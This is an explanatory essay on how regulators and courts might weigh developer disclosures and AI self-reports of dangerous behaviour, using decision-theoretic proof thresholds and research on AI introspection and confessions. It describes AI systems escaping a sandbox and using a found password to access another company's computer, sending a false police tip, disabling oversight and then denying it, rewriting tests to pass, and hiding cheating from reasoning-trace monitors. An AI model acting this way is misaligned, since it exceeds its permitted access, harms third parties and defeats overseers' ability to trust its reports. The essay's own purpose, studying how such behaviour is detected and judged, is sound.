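# Evidence Standards for Acting on Disclosures of Dangerous AI Behaviour

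## Who discloses dangerous AI behaviour, and what can follow

Companies that build advanced AI systems sometimes report that one of them has done something dangerous, such as escaping its test environment. The systems also make statements about their own conduct, usually when asked. A regulator or court that receives such a report must decide how much it proves, and whether that is enough to halt the system, fine the company or make it pay damages. In law, the standard of proof is how probable a claim must be before an institution may act on it.

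In an invented case, a developer called Larkfield is testing a coding model inside a sandbox, a sealed copy of a company network that should have no route to the internet. During the test, the model reaches the internet through a badly configured server and logs in to a freight company's computer with a password it found on a public web page. It copies one file and returns to its task. The freight company notices nothing, but two days later Larkfield's staff notice the traffic, stop the test and write to the regulator. They enclose a transcript in which an engineer asks the model about the freight company's computer. The model replies that it left the sandbox, that it knew the task did not permit this, and that it wanted the file to finish the task.

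In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a model assigned to fill in a practice copy of a US government form had gone to the real one. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the practice version failed to load, and the model found the live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there.

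### The reports and the possible responses

Larkfield's letter is a developer disclosure, which is a developer's statement, voluntary or required by law, that its system behaved dangerously or can do so. The model's reply is an AI self-report, a statement by an AI system about its own conduct, reasoning or aims. The letter and the reply agree, but they are not independent sources, because the regulator received the transcript through Larkfield. The engineer had also mentioned the freight company's computer before the model answered, so some of the agreement may come from the question. Corroboration means support from a source that does not depend on the reporter. The freight company's own access logs would provide it, but the regulator does not have them yet.

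Outsiders sometimes disclose dangerous AI behaviour before the developer does. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, credits independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators, as well as developers, with bringing that year's incidents to public notice.

The regulator could respond with a restriction, which is a protective measure on the system such as a suspension, limited access or a halt to training. A regulator or court could impose a sanction, which is a penalty on Larkfield for breaking a rule. The freight company could try to establish liability, which is Larkfield's legal duty to compensate those its system has harmed.

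These responses require proof of different things. A restriction depends on what the model might do if it keeps running, so it can be right even if Larkfield followed every rule. A sanction depends on whether Larkfield broke a rule, even if the company has since deleted the model and no danger remains. Liability depends on how much harm the intrusion did to the freight company and whether the law makes Larkfield answer for it. Restriction is therefore based on future risk and the other two on past events, but the division is not perfectly clean. Regulators fine companies partly to deter the next breach, and the best evidence of what a model will do is often what it has already done.

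Bills before the US Congress also divide into restrictions and liability. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", a test that concerns future harm. The survey also covers two liability bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers.

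### How evidence becomes a decision

Four legal terms describe the route from a report to a decision, and people often run them together.

Admissibility is whether a court may consider a piece of evidence. A judge might exclude the Larkfield transcript, for example, if nobody can show that it is complete and unaltered. Agencies usually work under looser rules than courts, so a regulator can still consider evidence that a court would exclude.

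Weight is how much the evidence, once considered, should influence the decision-maker. A judge can admit the transcript but give it almost no weight because the engineer's question suggested the answer.

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is insufficient. It usually falls on the party that wants something done, such as a prosecutor, a plaintiff or an agency seeking a fine. Legislators can also reverse it. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so an inconclusive trial keeps the medicine off the market. If the evidence leaves the regulator evenly split on whether Larkfield's model would escape again, the outcome depends on who carries the burden. The model keeps running if the regulator carries it and stays off if Larkfield does.

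The standard of proof is the height of the bar. The usual standards, from lowest to highest, are these:

| Standard | What the decision-maker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that point towards the claim, short of belief in it | A US police officer briefly stops a man who is trying car doors at night |
| Reasonable grounds | An objective basis for believing the claim | Judges of the International Criminal Court issue an arrest warrant |
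| Balance of probabilities (in the US, preponderance of the evidence) | The claim is more likely true than false | A patient wins a negligence suit against a surgeon |
| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is highly probable | A US state commits someone to a psychiatric hospital against their will |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt about the claim remains | A criminal court convicts a defendant of theft |

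The balance of probabilities, meaning anything above 50 per cent, is the only standard with an agreed number. Courts have mostly declined to put percentages on the others. The labels also vary between legal systems. English civil courts have no separate "clear and convincing" tier, and English police may arrest on "reasonable grounds for suspecting", which spans the two lowest rows of the table.

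An evidence standard applies to a particular claim, so the same letter might meet a high standard for one claim and fail a low standard for another. Larkfield's letter is strong evidence that the model left the sandbox. It is much weaker evidence that Larkfield broke a rule, since a company can lose control of a test without breaking one. The letter contains nothing about what harm the intrusion did to the freight company.

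### Which disclosures the law compels

Larkfield wrote voluntarily. Whether the law would have required it to depends on where the company operates and what the escape led to.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Jones Day's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards For Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* (2025) summarises reportable incidents as those relating to death, bodily injury, property damage or loss of control of a model, and notes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for the largest developers.

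The statutory definition is tighter than that summary suggests. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), or their alteration or theft, where death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, where "catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage;
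- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Larkfield's model hurt nobody, so the first three do not apply. The fourth would require deception, and neither the letter nor the transcript shows any. If the model had told the engineer that it disguised its traffic to get past the monitor, Larkfield would have had to consider whether the event was reportable, and its answer would have relied on an AI self-report.

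New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find that the Act and an Illinois statute with the same deadline and start date use essentially the same definition as California's law. New York will therefore receive reports sooner, but about the same narrow class of events. They judge that no AI breakout up to the end of November 2026 had clearly met the definition.

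A deadline that runs from discovery also does little about slow discovery. One of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July 2026. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. With similar timing, a company could meet a 15-day deadline even though the police went more than two months without knowing the tip was false.

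The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document "serious incidents" and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for such models. These models can do many kinds of task and are powerful enough to do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Act doesn't specify a number of days for reporting, but a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report that range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen, with five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

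The difficulty is again deciding what counts as serious. The Act lists death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. One copied file at a freight company probably falls outside that list. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but as Fischer and Presta point out, the guidance is not binding.

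Both regimes were tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. GovAI reports that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, while OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, even though OpenAI may have had no clear duty to report the incident.

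California may lower its threshold. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The existing definition stands until legislators change it.

### The federal position and the White House demand

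As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. The FRONTIER Act would create one, but according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill was still being revised and its Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes.

In the meantime, some general duties apply, which the broadcaster CNA listed in a September 2026 explainer. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. A model that misbehaves in testing may trigger neither duty if it exposes no such data and the incident is not material to investors, which is probably true of Larkfield's model.

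On 9 October 2026, the White House told AI companies that they had to report incidents. The demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had announced five days earlier, and was a response to Anthropic's disclosure of the visa applications and other incidents. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for AI.) *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the full statement, which says that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that the process "is not optional". The statement cites no statute and does not define an incident. Curi and colleagues observed that it also did not make clear how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalty would be for failing to report.

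A legal basis for it is hard to find elsewhere. The task force pointed to an agreement that President Trump had secured from the leading developers. This was evidently the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, before Trump announced the task force. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that signing was voluntary and that the accord seems to carry no legal force. It adds that Trump gave no indication of what authority the task force would have when he announced it.

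The administration's later conduct fits that reading. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) relays a White House account that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Two days later its chair, Jay Clayton, was still presenting mandatory reporting as something under consideration, according to *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (MeriTalk, 2026). By mid-November the members were discussing progress towards national reporting standards, and *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (CNA) described them as "a group of advisers". That month they also urged regulators to be lenient with companies whose defences had been overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks, according to *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* (Geller).

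On the public evidence, the October demand created no enforceable duty, but a developer would still be unwise to ignore it. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can already pursue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. CNA suggests that concealing known dangers in an AI system could qualify. The breach would then be the deception of consumers, and the developer's failure to report would be part of the evidence.

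The clearest federal text so far is voluntary. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published practices for handling incidents while developers train and evaluate AI agents. The practices define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. Hoefer stresses that an event can count even if it affects no one outside the developer, and that actions directed mainly by an attacker are excluded. The practices also cover near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. They are the only American text that plainly describes Larkfield's escape, which easily fits the definition of a control incident, but Larkfield is not required to follow them.

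## How the cost of error sets the standard of proof

A regulator that receives a letter like Larkfield's could act on a false claim, perhaps by suspending a harmless model, or ignore a true one and leave a dangerous model running. A higher standard of proof makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely, so the right standard depends on how much harm each would do.

### Deriving the threshold

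Let p be the probability that the claim is true, given everything the regulator knows. Let C(false action) be the cost of acting when the claim is false, and C(missed action) the cost of failing to act when it is true. Each cost is how much worse the outcome is than it would have been under the correct decision, so a correct decision has zero cost.

If the regulator acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false action). If it does not act, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × C(missed action). Acting is better when it has the lower expected cost:

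(1 − p) × C(false action) < p × C(missed action)

Collecting the terms that contain p and dividing gives the threshold:

p > C(false action) / [C(false action) + C(missed action)]

The law professor John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in a 1968 article, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* counts as seminal. In a criminal trial, the false action is convicting an innocent person and the missed action is acquitting a guilty one. A 2012 class handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, gives his rule as P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the disutility of acquitting a guilty person and Di that of convicting an innocent one. This is the same threshold with the numerator and denominator divided by the cost of false action.

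Justice John Marshall Harlan of the US Supreme Court took a similar view in a 1970 opinion, which Louis Kaplow (2012) quotes in *Burden of Proof*. Harlan thought the standard of proof for each kind of case should reflect how much each of the two possible errors harms society.

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the costs of the two errors, so it stays the same if both become ten times as large. High stakes alone are therefore not a reason to demand more proof. Kaplow makes this point about criminal trials, where higher stakes usually make a mistaken acquittal worse as well as a mistaken conviction.

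### Three thresholds for one claim

Suppose Larkfield's model had also told the engineer that it disguised its traffic to get past the company's monitor. The regulator wants to know whether it did. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that every decision depends on this one fact, though real decisions usually depend on different claims. A model that disguises its traffic is dangerous until Larkfield rebuilds its sandbox, which will take two weeks, and an imaginary law penalises any developer whose model does this. All the figures in this example are invented.

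| Decision | Cost of false action | Cost of missed action | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model for two weeks | 20 | 480 | 20/500 = 4 per cent |
| Impose a civil penalty | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 50 per cent |
| Convict the developer of a crime | 10 | 1 | 10/11 = 91 per cent |

The middle row treats the two errors as equally bad, which is easiest to defend in a claim for damages. Someone has to bear the harm once it has happened, and if the freight company loses its case, it bears the loss. A criminal court, by contrast, can leave everyone unpunished, as the MIT OpenCourseWare handout observes. A regulator can also choose not to fine anyone, so a 50 per cent threshold is less obviously right for fines than for damages. If a mistaken fine is three times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 75 per cent, a figure that some people loosely associate with "clear and convincing" evidence.

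### What the report adds

To estimate p, the regulator starts from a prior, the probability of the claim before the report arrives. Suppose models disguise their traffic in 2 per cent of sandbox escapes. That is below even the 4 per cent threshold, so without a report the regulator should leave the model running.

How far the report should raise the probability depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that models that have disguised their traffic admit it half the time when an engineer asks, and that models that have not done so "admit" it 5 per cent of the time. The ratio is 10. (Real rates have to come from experiments on real models.)

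Out of 1,000 escapes, 20 involve disguised traffic. Ten of those 20 models confess truthfully and 49 of the other 980 confess falsely, so 10 of the 59 confessions are true. The probability that Larkfield's model disguised its traffic is therefore about 17 per cent. The confession is still probably false, because disguised traffic is so rare, but 17 per cent is more than four times what a suspension requires, though far too low for a civil penalty.

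Next, the freight company sends its own access logs, which contain the pattern that disguised traffic would leave. Suppose this pattern appears in 80 per cent of true cases and 4 per cent of false ones, a ratio of 20. It would appear with 8 of the 10 true confessions and about 2 of the 49 false ones. The probability that the confession is true rises to about 80 per cent, which is enough for the civil penalty but not for a conviction.

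The same calculation is quicker in odds. A prior of 2 per cent is odds of 1 to 49, and multiplying by 10 and then by 20 gives 200 to 49. From this prior, the regulator can suspend the model if the evidence has a combined likelihood ratio of just over 2. A civil penalty requires a ratio above 49, and a conviction requires one above 490. The confession and the logs have a combined ratio of 200, which is enough for a civil penalty but not for a conviction.

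### Why the logs must be independent

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if a false confession does not make a misleading log more likely. The freight company's logs probably meet this condition, since its computers recorded the traffic independently of the model and Larkfield.

Suppose instead that the logs come from Larkfield and that the model wrote them as a running record of its actions. A model that gives an engineer a false account may have put the same account in its log. If it always does, all 59 confessions come with a matching log, and 10 of them are still true. The log would have been useful evidence on its own, but once the regulator has the confession, the log's likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the confession is true stays at 17 per cent.

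Partial dependence removes only part of the record's value as evidence. If the record matches every true confession and half of the false ones, its ratio is 2 and the probability rises only to 29 per cent. A regulator that still multiplied the odds by 20 would put the probability at 80 per cent and fine Larkfield on evidence it had largely counted twice.

### How the standard changes conduct

The calculation so far treats the number of true and false cases as fixed. That is reasonable for a suspension, which concerns what a model will do next, but less so for a fine, because developers who expect fines behave differently. Kaplow, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, adds this effect to the analysis.

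Lowering the standard of proof for fines deters some harmful acts, but it also chills some benign ones, because innocent people face a higher risk of a mistaken fine. In one of Kaplow's examples, a lower standard raises the expected fine for a harmful act from 100 to 110. This deters only people who would gain between 100 and 110 from the act, since those who would gain less were already deterred and those who would gain more still go ahead. If the act does 300 of harm, preventing it is worth about 195, after subtracting the roughly 105 the person would have gained. The expected fine for a benign act rises from 10 to 12, which chills acts worth about 11 each. On these numbers, the lower standard is an improvement unless it chills 18 or more benign acts for each harmful act it deters.

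For a developer, the harmful act might be testing a powerful model in a carelessly built sandbox, and the benign act might be testing it in a well-built sandbox that fails anyway. If careful developers run fewer tests because they could be fined on thin evidence, nobody finds the dangers those tests would have exposed. Fines may also discourage developers from reporting what they find.

The best standard for a sanction could therefore be well above or well below 50 per cent, depending on how many harmful and benign acts a small change in the standard would deter or encourage. Raising the standard may not reduce mistaken fines, because when benign acts that look suspicious are less likely to be punished, more people do them and more innocent people come before the tribunal.

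Kaplow's answer is much closer to Kaplan's formula when the decision is about future conduct, as with licences, drug approvals and mergers. The tribunal then decides directly whether the activity goes ahead, so the prior and the costs of error both belong in the calculation. An examiner should be surer of a driver who will carry hazardous materials than of one who wants an ordinary licence. When a decision both controls future conduct and deters other people, Kaplow would weigh the two effects together. For example, revoking a drunk driver's licence takes that driver off the road and deters others from drinking before they drive.

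Suspending an AI model is mostly a decision about future conduct, although a long suspension also deters. The 4 per cent threshold is therefore better supported than the 50 and 91 per cent thresholds, which do not account for how penalties affect other developers.

### Objections to the formula

An obvious complaint is that the costs and the prior are guesses, and arithmetic makes them look like measurements. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), Tribe concluded that mathematical methods were far less useful than their supporters claimed, both for conducting trials and for designing the trial system. According to *Human Information Processing and Adjudication* (1980), he did not object to quantitative evidence as such but thought that building mathematics into a court's fact-finding would do more harm than good.

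A regulator that leaves out the numbers still relies on guesses, however. If it refuses to suspend any model until danger is more likely than not, it assumes that a needless suspension costs as much as a missed danger. Writing the figures down lets others dispute them and shows how wrong they can be before the decision changes. At a probability of 17 per cent, the suspension is justified if a missed danger costs at least five times as much as a needless suspension, and the illustration assumed 24 times. If the assumed costs are right, the prior could fall from 2 per cent to about 0.4 per cent without changing the decision. If the costs and the prior were both that wrong, the suspension would not be justified, because the two errors multiply.

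This reply is weaker when the missed danger is a catastrophe. Nobody can say with confidence whether a catastrophe would be 50 times as bad as a suspension or 50,000 times. Once the figure passes 49, the 2 per cent prior alone would justify suspending every model that escapes a sandbox, with or without a confession. The formula's answer then depends almost entirely on the guess about how bad the catastrophe would be.

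Another objection is that a high probability isn't enough for blame, even if the numbers are right. Philosophers call this the proof paradox. In a standard example, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. The other prisoner knew nothing of the plan, and no evidence shows which one he was. A prosecutor who picks a prisoner at random can show a 99 per cent probability of guilt, well above the 91 per cent threshold, yet most people think a conviction would be wrong. Courts have had similar doubts in civil cases. In 1902, Maine's highest court required a plaintiff to produce more than favourable odds.

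The same problem could arise with AI developers. Suppose audits attribute 60 per cent of sandbox escapes to a breach of some safety rule. That figure would exceed the 50 per cent threshold for fining Larkfield, and every other developer with an escape, before anyone had looked at what Larkfield did. Most philosophers who write on the paradox think the intuition against such findings is sound, though they disagree about why. One explanation is that a court must know the defendant is culpable, and a statistic about a group cannot give it that knowledge about one member.

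The paradox concerns blame, and a restriction need not blame anyone. Few people would object if the prison governor locked all 100 prisoners in their cells overnight, including the innocent one. For a sanction, however, meeting the threshold should be necessary but not sufficient, and some of the evidence must concern the particular developer's case. The confession and the freight company's logs meet that requirement because they are evidence about one incident at Larkfield. The 2 per cent prior would not meet it, and a prior of 60 per cent would not either.

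One criticism of the low threshold for restriction is that "better safe than sorry" can justify almost anything. The precautionary principle is the idea that regulators should act against serious risks without waiting for certainty. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) contrasts moderate and strong versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration holds only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, by a group of scientists, officials and activists, goes further. It calls for precautions even when nobody has established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

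Sunstein argues that the strong version gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Suspending Larkfield's model might leave security holes open that the model would have found, or send its users to a worse model. A principle that forbids risky steps would forbid both suspending the model and leaving it running. In his view, people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, for example, and an escaped model is much easier to picture than a security hole that nobody found.

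The threshold formula avoids the paralysis because it includes the harm that restriction does. Suppose hospitals rely on Larkfield's model to repair their software during a wave of cyberattacks, so a needless suspension would do 120 units of harm instead of 20. The threshold rises to 20 per cent, and a 17 per cent probability no longer justifies suspension. Sunstein accepts that a low probability of disaster can justify costly precautions. His criticism applies to a regulator that counts the harm from suspension as zero, and some people who call for halting AI systems come close to doing that.

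### Reversibility and waiting for more evidence

A two-week suspension costs only 20 partly because the regulator can lift it. Permanently withdrawing the model might cost 480 if the model was harmless, which would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. The confession alone would justify the suspension but not the withdrawal.

Reversibility matters more when better evidence is on its way. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, recommends that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood buy an "option" to prevent it later. In finance, an option is a right that its holder can choose whether to use later. An investor might buy land whose gold is too expensive to mine today, in case mining becomes cheaper. A regulator that orders a temporary suspension similarly accepts a known loss now so that it can still prevent the harm once it knows more. Sunstein (2008),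 in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, calls this "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn".

The better approach depends on what could happen during the wait. Suppose the freight company's logs will arrive tomorrow and settle the question. The regulator can suspend the model today, or wait and suspend it tomorrow if the logs confirm the claim. Suppose also that half of the suspension's cost of 20 comes from shutting the model down and restarting it, however long it stays off. A needless one-day suspension then costs about 11. If the danger is the same on each of the 14 days, leaving a dangerous model running for one more day costs about 34. The threshold for suspending today is 11/(11 + 34), or about 24 per cent, so if the probability that the model is dangerous is 17 per cent, the regulator should wait for the logs.

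Now suppose the danger is that the model will copy itself beyond Larkfield's control tonight. Waiting a day would risk nearly the whole 480, so the threshold falls to about 2 per cent. The regulator should suspend the model immediately, even though the report and the prior have not changed. Waiting is also pointless if the new evidence could not change the decision, or if the freight company has already deleted its logs.

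Irreversibility can also be a reason against restriction. Sunstein notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can get the time back. Larkfield cannot recover two weeks of sales, and some of its customers may not return. The suspension remains a low-cost option only while the regulator uses the time to collect evidence. If the model is harmless and the regulator keeps renewing the suspension without learning anything, each two-week renewal adds 10 to the cost, since the cost of shutting the model down and restarting it arises only once. After 94 weeks the total is 480, equal to the harm that the original suspension was meant to prevent. To justify a 94-week suspension from the start, the regulator would have needed a 50 per cent probability that the model was dangerous.

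## What an AI system's own report is worth

The 17 per cent probability that Larkfield's model had disguised its traffic depended on invented rates of 50 per cent for true confessions and 5 per cent for false ones. Researchers can measure such rates by giving a model a known property, then asking both that model and one without the property whether they have it. The answers so far range from nearly worthless to very good, depending on the model's training and the wording of the question.

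### When a statement counts as evidence

In the original transcript, Larkfield's model claimed that it left the sandbox, that it knew the task did not permit this, and that it wanted the file in order to finish the task. Each claim is evidence only if the model had access to the fact, reported it sincerely, and would have said something else if the fact had been different.

Access is easiest to establish for the first claim. A language model normally carries nothing over from one session to the next, so it can describe an earlier action only if its context (the text it processes before replying) contains a record of that action. The regulator therefore needs to know whether Larkfield's engineer asked the question in the original session, where the model could read the log-in commands, or in a new session, where it had only the engineer's description of the incident. The other two claims concern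 what happened inside the model, and the commands may contain no trace of that.

A report is sincere if the model reports what it represents as true. A model can have the full record in its context and still deny what it did, for example because its operator told it to keep part of the task secret.

The third condition, which Lindsey (2026) calls grounding in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, is that a model's description of its internal state must causally depend on that state. Lindsey's example of an ungrounded statement is a model correctly calling itself a transformer-based language model, because it learned the phrase in training and did not inspect anything to produce the statement. A model that apologises whenever an engineer sounds annoyed is also making ungrounded statements. Some of its apologies will be apt, but they are not evidence that it did anything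 wrong.

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, also doesn't count an answer as introspection if the model could have inferred it from its own earlier output. Such an answer may still be true, but it adds little to the record. If Larkfield's model read its own commands and worked out from them that it had left the sandbox, a regulator that already has those commands learns almost nothing from the confession.

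### Four kinds of self-report

The Larkfield transcript contains a self-report given in answer to a question. Investigators will see this kind of self-report most often, and it is also the kind most easily influenced by suggestion.

An unprompted report avoids that problem because nobody suggested its content with a question. A model might stop halfway through a task to tell its operator that it has reached a live website. It might also write to other agents, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face break-in, where investigators used the messages as evidence. A model's silence, however, is weak evidence that nothing happened unless someone knows how often the model reports such events when they occur.

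A trained confession comes from a model that its developer has trained to admit faults, either when asked or at the end of each task. Its value depends on how well that training worked, which can be tested on cases where the developer already knows the truth.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a model generates before it gives its answer. Investigators are interested in it because it isn't addressed to them. Developers use it to monitor models during a task, and it may record a plan before the model acts on it.

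### How well models report their internal states

Lindsey tested introspection by planting a "thought" in a model and asking about it. He first recorded the model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it processes text, while it responded to "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust". He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented dust. He added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. To succeed, the model had to answer yes, identify the concept, and report the injection before using the word, because otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own reply.

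At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. Anthropic's publicly released models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. Some unreleased variants, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals with less emphasis on honesty, often reported thoughts that nobody had injected. The rate of false reports therefore depends partly on training, so a regulator can't assume that a figure for one model holds for a variant of it.

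The wording of the question also affected the answers. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, its answer was yes 20 per cent of the time with no concept injected and 42 per cent with one. Only 2 of the 50 replies under injection suggested that the model had detected the concept.

Another of his experiments tested a model's reports about its intentions. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a conversation as if the model had written it, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he also added the activation pattern for bread at an earlier point in the conversation, the model said the word was intentional. This answer evidently drew on the model's earlier internal state, so it had some grounding, but it was false because the model had not chosen the word.

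Larkfield's model said it wanted the file so that it could finish the task. That may be a report of an internal state, or the model may have read the commands and given the most plausible explanation for them. Lindsey warns that even when a model correctly detects an injection, it often adds details about the experience that nobody can verify and that may be made up. For the same reason, a regulator should give the stated motive much less weight than the statement that the model left the sandbox.

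Injection is also an unnatural test. In a follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the experimenters tell the model beforehand that half of the trials will contain an injected thought. No investigator can tell a model the true frequency of sandbox escapes. Opus 4.1 is also now well behind the strongest models. Current models may do better than 20 per cent, since the most capable models in Lindsey's study performed best, but capability did not strongly predict performance among the rest.

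### Training a model to confess

Models often deny misconduct when asked directly. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites earlier tests in which OpenAI's o1 did things such as disabling its own oversight, then usually kept denying it under follow-up questions. The paper tests whether a small amount of training on an unrelated subject can reduce such denials.

They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half, the model gave a wrong answer and then said it was false when the user asked whether it was true. In the other half, it gave a right answer and confirmed it. None of the exchanges involved secret aims.

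The researchers then gave the model long tasks, some with a hidden objective and strict instructions not to disclose it. In one task, the model had to plan a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards they asked it whether it had a hidden objective. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to one. The fine-tuned model achieved an F1 score of 0.98. F1 combines the share of real cases that a test catches with the share of its positive results that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The fine-tuned model falsely admitted a hidden objective in 0 to 1 per cent of cases where it had none. Together, these figures imply that it missed roughly 4 per cent of the real ones. By asking further questions, the researchers recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

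These rates are far better than the 50 and 5 per cent assumed in the Larkfield calculation. But if only 2 per cent of models had a hidden objective, about a third of all admissions would still be false, even with a false admission rate of 1 per cent.

The confessions also showed only what the operator had told the fine-tuned model to do, not whether the model had done it. Models completed the hidden objective in 45 to 100 per cent of runs, so a regulator that treated "I was told to share the location" as proof that the model shared it would sometimes be wrong, even though the confession was sincere. That error could decide the outcome of a case over a fine or damages.

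Li and colleagues ran another version in which the fine-tuned model answered questions about transcripts that the original GPT-4.1 had produced. It detected hidden objectives only slightly less well, but recovered fewer details. Much of the skill therefore lies in reading a transcript candidly, which a model can do without having taken part. The resulting "confession" is closer to an analyst's opinion than to a witness's memory, but it is still useful to an investigator who can't trust the original model.

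The training teaches something closer to candour than to accuracy, so a model's confession can be honest but wrong. The researchers built a training set from hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Teaching the model to admit errors according to the true answers removed most of the training's effect on hidden objectives, while teaching it to answer according to its own mistaken beliefs restored much of that effect.

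All of this concerned objectives the researchers had written into the model's instructions. Li and colleagues caution that a model might pick up an objective during training that it can't put into words, and that their results might not apply to such cases.

### Why developers score confessions separately

Li and colleagues trained by example, while a method that OpenAI researchers described in December 2025 uses rewards. The model completes a task and then writes a confession about how it did so. Training rewards the confession for honesty, separately from the reward for the task.

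An example with invented numbers shows why the two rewards are kept separate. Suppose a model earns 10 points for making a program pass its tests, which it did by rewriting the tests, and can earn 1 more for an honest confession. It gets 11 points if it confesses and 10 if it denies cheating, so training favours confession. If the developer took back the 10 points whenever the model confessed, the model would get 1 point for confessing and still get 10 for denying, unless the graders discovered the cheating on their own. Training would then favour denial, particularly of the misconduct that is hardest to detect, where confessions are most valuable.

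In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that when training penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning trace, the model learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

One drawback of separate rewards is that the model keeps its points for cheating, so a confession exposes the fault without discouraging it. Likewise, Li and colleagues' fine-tuned model pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before. Another drawback is that graders can mistakenly conclude that a model cheated, in which case they will reward it for a false confession.

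### What reasoning traces reveal

A trace is faithful if its steps are the ones that produced the answer. Researchers can't read a model's internal reasoning directly, so they look for signs of a mismatch. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes one method from earlier work, which is to cut a trace short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably did not determine it.

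*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for mismatches between models' stated reasoning and how they reached their answers, using standard test questions without planting hints or altering the reasoning traces. One sign of a mismatch is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each with a different argument. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

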